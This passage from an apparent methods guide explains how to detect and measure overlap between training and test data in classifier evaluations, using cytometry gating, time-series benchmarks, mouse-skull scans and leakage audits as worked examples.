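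For recall, the sample size is the number of cells in the population. Anglin calculates that measuring a recall of 0.90 to within 0.05 takes about 140 independent positive cases. At three cells per sample, that is nearly 50 samples, and more if cells from the same sample are similar. Anglin also advises against using the plain bootstrap for F1 when there are few positives. Hong and colleagues found F1 unstable when only 1% of records were positive, especially with few units.

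### Report the same method at several levels

One score can't show why a classifier falls short. An evaluator who tests the same method on familiar samples, new samples and new runs can see where the accuracy goes. This invented table describes 30 samples from three runs:

| Test data | Units tested | Mean accuracy | 95% interval | Lowest sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out events from training samples | 30 samples | 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.95 |
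| New samples from familiar runs | 30 samples | 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.78 |
| New runs | 3 runs | 0.86 | Too few runs (0.93, 0.88, 0.77) | 0.61 |

Accuracy falls by 5 points when the sample is new and by another 7 when the run is new. More labelled samples, or a classifier that adjusts to each sample as GateNet does, might reduce the first drop. The remedy for the second is training data from more runs or better calibration. If all three scores were low, the more likely causes would be overlapping populations or inconsistent labels.

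One cross-validation can supply the first two rows. In each round, the evaluator sets aside a fifth of the events in every training sample, trains on the rest, and scores both the set-aside events and the held-out samples. Each sample then has both scores, so the evaluator can calculate the drop for each one. The third row needs a second cross-validation that holds out runs and trains on about the same number of samples. Otherwise, part of the drop will come from the smaller training set.

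For most uses, the top row is only a diagnostic. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer warn in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) that repeating a split at the wrong level can give a stable score for the wrong task.

The evaluator should also show every sample's score, for instance as a row of dots. Fisch and colleagues found that most samples scored consistently but a few scored much lower, which an average would hide. The lowest score is informative, but it tends to drop as the number of samples grows, so the worst of 200 samples will usually score lower than the worst of ten. Reporting the number of samples below a fixed, clinically chosen threshold avoids this problem.

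### What ten samples can show

Ten samples are enough to detect large failures. If a classifier scores 0.99 on familiar samples and 0.75 on ten new ones, the drop is real unless scores vary enormously between the new samples. Ten samples can also show which of two classifiers is better if the results are consistent. If the two were equally good, one would beat the other on all ten samples only about once in 500 tests. A result of eight to two, or more lopsided, would occur about once in nine tests, so eight to two is weak evidence of a difference.

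Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the average. With a ρ of 0.05, the Wilson calculation above gives an interval of 0.885 to 0.965 around a score of 0.936. Narrowing the margin to one point either way would take about 116 samples, no matter how many events each contains. In a similar example from Anglin, with 400 texts and a ρ of 0.1, the margin is 4.3 points when each person contributes ten texts and 9.3 points when each contributes 50.

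Ten samples provide very little information about rare failures. If a classifier does well on all ten, it could still fail on as many as 26% of future samples, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 samples without a failure.

These figures assume that the ten samples are independent draws from the population the claim is about. If they come from two runs and the claim is about new runs, there are only two independent units, and close agreement among the scores doesn't make the estimate precise. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) gives the same warning about its own bootstrap intervals, which were narrow even though there were only five data sets to resample. The narrow intervals showed that those five were similar, but a sixth could still differ.

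## Check a finished evaluation for overlap between training and test data

Most people who judge a classifier's score did not produce it. They can often tell from the paper alone whether the training and test data shared units. Those who can get the data can also repeat parts of the evaluation to measure how much the overlap raised the score.

### Questions to ask of the paper

| Question | Warning sign |
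|---|---|
| Which future data does the claim cover? | A claim about new patients, with no new patients in the test |
| How many units are there, and how many are in the test set? | Only the number of records appears |
| What did the split assign to each side? | A "random 80:20 split" with no unit named |
| Could whole units make up a test set of that size? | A 10% test set from six people |
| Does each label come from several sources? | Patients from one hospital, controls from another |
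| Which data decided the settings and the stopping point? | The same held-out records that gave the final score |
| Who labelled the test data, and which records did they leave out? | Undefined numeric codes, or a large ungated share missing from the score |
| What does the margin of error treat as independent? | ±0.001 from a dozen patients |
| Is there a score for each unit? | One pooled number |
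| Do the released files identify the units? | One big table with no sample or patient column |

A missing answer is a reason to write to the authors, but it isn't evidence of overlap, because many papers with sound splits describe them badly.

Simple arithmetic on the size of the test set can be decisive. *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) applies this check to a system that lets rescue drones recognise ten human gestures. Liu and Szirányi filmed six people, reduced each video frame to the positions of 18 body joints, and trained a neural network on the result. They reported over 99% accuracy after a random 90:10 split. If the six people supplied similar numbers of frames, holding out even one person would take about 17% of the data. One person might have supplied only a tenth of the frames, but a random draw would not have selected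 exactly that person's frames. The test set therefore almost certainly contained nobody new, although a rescue drone will mostly see strangers.

Varga also notes that in the published plots, nearly every gesture scored close to 100% and test accuracy stayed slightly above training accuracy. These signs are weaker evidence of leakage, because an easy task would give the same plots. Software also often computes training accuracy while the network is still improving, which can put it below test accuracy even with a good split. Varga showed the curves to three language models and all three flagged possible leakage, but Varga had prompted them to look for it. Nobody reran the experiment with people held out, so the accuracy on new people is unknown.

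### Search for copies across the split

If the data are available, the easiest test is to search for identical records. Swelam and colleagues did this for the UCR time-series archive by computing a hash of each series, a short code that is the same whenever all the values are the same. They gave missing values one fixed code so that identical gaps would match, then looked for hashes that appeared in both the training and test sets. They also noted whether the copies had the same label.

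An evaluator who finds copies should score them separately from the rest of the test set. The table gives separate scores for five of the archive's data sets, using Swelam and colleagues' results for MiniRocket, a standard time-series classifier. The last column is the total accuracy minus the accuracy on the series without a copy.

| Data set | Test series with a copy in training | Accuracy on copies | Accuracy on the rest | Effect on the total |
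|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 2,753 of 16,800 | 0.992 | 0.722 | +0.044 |
| Worms | 10 of 77 | 1.000 | 0.701 | +0.039 |
| InlineSkate | 6 of 550 | 1.000 | 0.471 | +0.006 |
| PowerCons | 67 of 180 | 1.000 | 0.991 | +0.003 |
| ElectricDevices | 208 of 7,711 | 0.365 | 0.752 | −0.010 |

PowerCons has by far the largest share of copies, but they barely affect MiniRocket's score because it classifies nearly all the other series correctly too. In ElectricDevices the copies lower the score, since 54 groups of identical series have conflicting labels and no classifier can get every copy right. The number of duplicates is therefore a poor guide to inflation without a separate score on the series that have no copies. Comparing that score with the original is still only approximate, because the copied series may be easier or harder than the others.

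Hashing misses near-duplicates, because a change in the last decimal place gives a different hash. For images or time series, the evaluator can find each test record's nearest training record and inspect the closest pairs. This doesn't work well for cytometry events, because every ordinary T cell has thousands of close neighbours, so it makes more sense to compare files. Two exports of one tube with different colour corrections will have the same number of events and the same scatter readings, because colour correction changes only the fluorescence channels.

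A search can also miss overlap. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a text data set whose first version was meant to hold out whole families of text for testing. No test row appeared word for word in the training data, and no family appeared in both sets. But all 114,321 test rows were built on phrases that also occurred in the training data, and the label depended on the phrase.

### Predict the source

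The next test checks whether records carry a recognisable trace of their source. The evaluator trains a classifier on records from every unit to predict the unit instead of the label, then scores it on other records from the same units. With 30 samples, chance accuracy is about 3%. For gating, this test is best done within one cell type, because otherwise the classifier may recognise a sample only by its unusual mix of cells.

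A high score means that a flexible model could exploit the source, not that the model under review did. In the marker model, for example, the background channel identifies every sample, but the single pooled threshold gains nothing from it. A low score is only weak reassurance, because a better classifier might have found a trace that this one missed.

If a paper's data record where each sample came from, the evaluator can also try to predict the label from that origin alone. Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, did this for 5,814 scans of mouse skulls pooled from 23 studies. They had trained a neural network to distinguish mutant mice from controls, and it was right on 87.2% of a balanced test set. A classifier given only the study each mouse came from scored 87.4%. Most controls came from studies that contained no mutants,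 so knowing the study was often enough to predict the label.

Equal scores don't prove that the network used the same shortcut, as Schuler and Schuler acknowledge. Their better evidence comes from breaking the results down by study. The network called 68% of the controls mutant if they came from a study that also supplied mutants, but only 4% of the controls from studies of natural variation between strains. Its AUC was 0.927 overall and 0.729 on the nine studies that had both mutants and controls in the test set. Even 0.729 is probably too high, since most of the mutant-control pairs used to calculate it still compare mice from different studies.

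The files themselves can also contain shortcuts. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) reports a classifier that was trained to diagnose childhood pneumonia from properties of the image files, without seeing the X-rays. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 under five-fold cross-validation within the training pool, but 0.496, about chance, on the benchmark's official test set. Merging the official training and test sets and splitting them again at random could put the same file signatures on both sides, so a classifier might score highly on that split without detecting any signs of pneumonia.

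### Shuffle labels between whole units

The shuffling test that Chaibub Neto and colleagues ran on Parkinson's recordings can show whether a classifier recognised the units its data came from. The evaluator keeps the published split, shuffles the labels between whole units and retrains the classifier, repeating this a few hundred times. Scores that stay well above chance come from recognising units. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers that could identify every child also scored above chance on shuffled diagnoses.

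The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the original is a p-value for whether the classifier learned something besides identity. The test needs enough units for this p-value to be small. With four ill and four healthy people, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels. A classifier can learn the true assignment and the one with every label swapped equally well, so the p-value can't fall below 2/70, or about 0.03. Small test sets also make the shuffled scores vary widely.

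If the shuffled and original scores are equal, there may still be a real signal. A classifier that recognises everyone in the test set already labels them all correctly, so detecting the disease cannot raise its score, and only a test on new people would reveal whether it can.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues note that their method doesn't apply directly when one unit carries several labels, as every cytometry sample does in gating. A simple adaptation is to swap two labels, such as helper and cytotoxic T cell, in a random half of the samples, in both the training and test events. If the samples are of similar size, a classifier that can't tell the samples apart will be right about half the time on those cells. The marker model's tree would learn which samples had swapped labels and score 97.7%.

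Shuffling the labels is also useful after a sound split, because it exposes other ways labels can leak. If the evaluator shuffles them, holds out whole units and reruns everything, including feature selection, the score should be near chance. A score of 80% would suggest that some step used the test labels. A score somewhat below chance is not a concern in a small study. With ten ill and ten healthy patients, for example, holding out one patient makes the opposite label more common in the training set, so a classifier that always guesses the more common label is wrong every time.

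### Hold out whole units and report the drop

To get the score the paper should have reported, the evaluator has to repeat the evaluation with whole units held out and the same tuning procedure, then report both scores and the difference. The tests so far don't give that score.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that detect malicious prompts, which are inputs written to make a language model misbehave. One of them, a logistic regression on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets of six source data sets that had also supplied training data. When the researchers held out each source data set whole, the AUC was 0.912. The classifier therefore misranked about 0.3% of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts on familiar sources and nearly 9% on new ones. Using an official test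 set doesn't prevent inflated scores if it comes from the same source as the training data. The 0.997 and 0.912 figures cover somewhat different mixes of prompts, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the split.

A drop can have causes other than recognition, such as a smaller training set, disagreement between the experts who gated the samples, or the mismatch Little objects to in Little and colleagues. The evaluator can measure the effect of the smaller training set by rerunning the original split with its training set reduced to the same size.

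Sometimes the rerun is impossible. Schuler and Schuler also trained a network to name the mutated gene, and each of their 16 gene labels came from one study. Holding out a study removes its labels from training, so the network would fail on them regardless of what it had learned about skulls. In that case, labels can still be compared within a study and strain. The network classified 84.8% of mice correctly, compared with 72.0% for a classifier given only records such as study, strain and sex. Of the network's 20 errors, 18 confused genes from the same study and the same strain of mouse. Some of those genes are biologically related, so a reader could have mistaken the errors for a sign that the network had learned the biology.

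Performance that doesn't drop can also mislead. Holding out samples makes no difference if the shift that matters comes from the run and every run appears in both the training and test data.

### An invented paper that reports 0.99

Suppose a laboratory reports a weighted F1 of 0.99 ± 0.001 for a program that sorts blood cells into six populations. The data are 25 files of 50,000 events each, from 12 patients measured in three runs. The laboratory pooled the 1.25 million events, tested the program on a random fifth of them, and concluded that it is ready for new patients.

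The reader can reject that conclusion as stated from the paper alone. The test set is a random fifth of the events and includes some from all 12 patients, so it contains no new patients. The margin of 0.001 was calculated as if the 250,000 events were independent. The paper doesn't show whether the program works on new patients, so the reader asks for the files and the list of samples.

| Check | Result |
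|---|---|
| Search for copies | Two files are the same tube; 16,000 test events (6.4%) have a copy in training |
| Score without the extra file | 0.99 |
| Name the sample from one event | Right for 35% of events; guessing gives 4% |
| Swap two T-cell names in half the samples | Right for 72% of those cells; 50% without recognition |
| Hold out whole samples | 0.95 |
| Hold out whole patients | 0.94 |
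| Hold out whole runs | 0.83 on average (0.91, 0.85 and 0.73) |

Removing the duplicate file doesn't change the score. The swap shows that the program recognises samples, though far from perfectly, but only the reruns show how much of the 0.99 depends on that recognition. On new patients from familiar runs, the program scores five points lower than the paper claimed.

The run-level figure averages only three numbers, and each round trained on two-thirds of the samples. To check whether the smaller training set lowered the score, the reader trains on two-thirds of the samples drawn from all three runs and tests on the rest. This gives 0.94, so the smaller training set doesn't explain the lower figure. If patients returned in different runs, even 0.83 may be a little high for a new patient in a new run.

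The result to report is 0.94 for new patients in these runs, with an interval based on 12 patients and a warning that the score may not hold for new runs. If the score on held-out patients had been 0.985, the authors' conclusion would have been roughly right, but their test still could not have supported it.

### What audits have found

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), the journal version of their 2022 preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that together had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, their list had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. That still seems to be the latest count, since work published in May 2026 cites the same total.

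Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage, four of which concern overlap or a mismatched test set. Duplicates can appear in both the training and test data. The test data can predate the training data. The two sets can share people or other units, which counts as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. The test data can also come from a narrower source than the claim covers, as when pneumonia models trained on one hospital's images fail on another's.

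In the running list, 11 of the 41 reviews report shared units and another four report duplicates. The frequency of the fault varies widely by field. Shared units affected 17 of 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging, 42 of 59 in one of molecular biology and 18 of 122 in one of neuroimaging. The list's total of 648 papers isn't a rate for science as a whole, because it depends on which fields have been checked. A single review of legal research supplies 156 of them. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan guess that the true number is vastly higher. They also suspect that medical fields dominate the list because researchers in those fields check their work more.

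In one field, civil war prediction, Kapoor and Narayanan reran the code of 12 papers, not just read them. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat decades-old logistic regression. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth. They add that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

Overlap occurs in benchmarks as well as in papers. In a November 2026 audit of the UCR archive's 128 data sets, Swelam and colleagues found 17 with duplicates and another 24 with shared sources. They confirmed a clean separation between training and test data for only seven and could not check 65. The other 15 are synthetic data or different periods of one continuing process. AI agents traced each data set to its original publication, other agents rechecked the evidence, and the researchers decided the disputed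 cases.

Some of the 41 flawed splits have only tiny flaws. One identical series is enough to put a data set among the 17, and in nine of those the copies make up less than 1% of the test set. The accuracy figures cover only duplicates, and nobody has measured how much the 24 shared sources raise scores.

### How much each kind of leakage adds

Two 2026 studies each measured inflation directly, by comparing the AUC of a clean evaluation with the AUC of one that was identical except for a single mistake.

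*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports 29 experiments on up to 2,047 public two-class tabular data sets, using five-fold cross-validation. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) covers only eight data sets, two of them synthetic. It reports 600 paired comparisons, from five mistakes tested on each data set with three kinds of classifier and five random splits. In the table, one point is 0.01 of AUC.

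| Mistake | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling with statistics from all the data | 0.0 points | −0.01 points |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | Not reported separately | −0.11 |
| Stopping training by the test score | +0.8 | Not tested |
| Keeping the best of ten models by test score | +4.0 | Not tested |
| Keeping the best of ten random seeds | +1.6 or +4.5, in two experiments | Not tested |
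| Target encoding on all the data | +2.1 | +2.42 |
| Feature selection on all the data | +0.1 with few features, +1.8 with many | +1.93 |
| Copies of test records in training | About +1.3 to +2.6 at 10% duplication | +1.52, with 20% of test records copied |
| Ignoring time order | +2.3, on 14 data sets | Not tested |
| Sharing units across the split | +1.0, on one data set | Not tested |

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of its records. If that average is computed before the split, it includes the test labels. Sharma added a meaningless categorical feature to each data set, so the whole gain from encoding it before the split was spurious. The gain was 5.87 points when a category had about two records and 0.61 points when it had fifty.

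Both studies found that mistakes that use the test labels or reuse the test records inflate scores. Fitting a scaler on all the data barely matters in data of this kind, although textbooks warn about it most. Both also found that flexible models gain more from copied records than rigid ones. In Sharma's benchmark, random forests gained 2.55 points and logistic regression gained 0.65. Roth found the smallest effect for naive Bayes, a very rigid model, and the largest for unrestrained decision trees.

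Some of the figures overstate the effect of these mistakes. Roth compares the best of ten models with one picked at random, so part of the four-point gap is the real advantage of a better model. Roth estimates that part at about a tenth for data sets of typical size and about nine-tenths at 100,000 rows. Sharma's feature-selection test added at least 150 columns of pure noise to each data set, a harsher setting than most. A mistake with a small average effect can still be harmful. One of the faulty civil-war papers had filled gaps in its training and test data together. Sharma tested only filling gaps with a plain median, and a more elaborate method can carry more information across the split.

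The one-point figure for shared units is the least informative in the table, because most public data sets are uploaded without identifier columns. Roth could test grouping on only one data set, about clicks on advertisements, and Sharma did not test it. Missing identifiers also affect every other row of the table, because both studies treat a random split as the clean baseline. If several records in a data set come from the same patient, the baseline is already inflated, and subtracting it hides the inflation.

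Where researchers do know who supplied each record, the gaps can be far larger. In two EEG experiments by Brookshire and colleagues, for instance, accuracy was 14 and 47 points lower on people who weren't in the training data. Those experiments probably overstate the typical effect, since researchers tend to publish on data where they expect a problem. Roth accepts that shared units may matter most in clinical data, but the benchmark isn't enough to establish whether they do.

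### What a written form can catch

Kapoor and Narayanan's remedy is the model info sheet, a form of 21 questions that researchers fill in alongside a paper. In their answers, researchers must argue that the test data played no part in training, that every input to the model is legitimate, and that the test data come from the population the claim is about. The form would have exposed each error in the four faulty civil-war papers.

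REFORMS, the later checklist by Kapoor and colleagues, covers the whole study in eight modules, from its goals to its limitations. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on its contents. Under one item, authors explain how they handled dependencies and duplicates between training and test data, for example by keeping all of a patient's samples on one side of the split. Under another, they report the number of individuals separately from the number of rows, which would have exposed the flaw in the invented paper. Authors can use the list while designing a study, referees can request it during review, and journals can require it. Authors and referees judge which items are relevant.

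A form makes researchers state things they could otherwise leave vague, but an honest answer can still be wrong. A researcher may truthfully write that each patient's samples stayed together, without knowing that one patient has two identifiers or that every control came from one run. Referees who know little about machine learning may not notice a subtle fault in the answers, and nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, which are often hard to get. Kapoor and colleagues cite a check of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% of those authors did not. They also describe two editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results in a special issue and succeeded for 7 of 12 papers.

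Someone also has to read the results of the overlap check. The file released with the *KinyaMed* data gave the leaked share of the faulty test set as 100% from the start, but people looked instead at the fields for exact matches and shared families, which were both zero.

Schuler and Schuler propose a remedy that requires less work from the reader, in which whoever assembles a pooled collection also publishes a table of its sources against its labels. Anyone could then see an empty column or a label with a single source before training a model.
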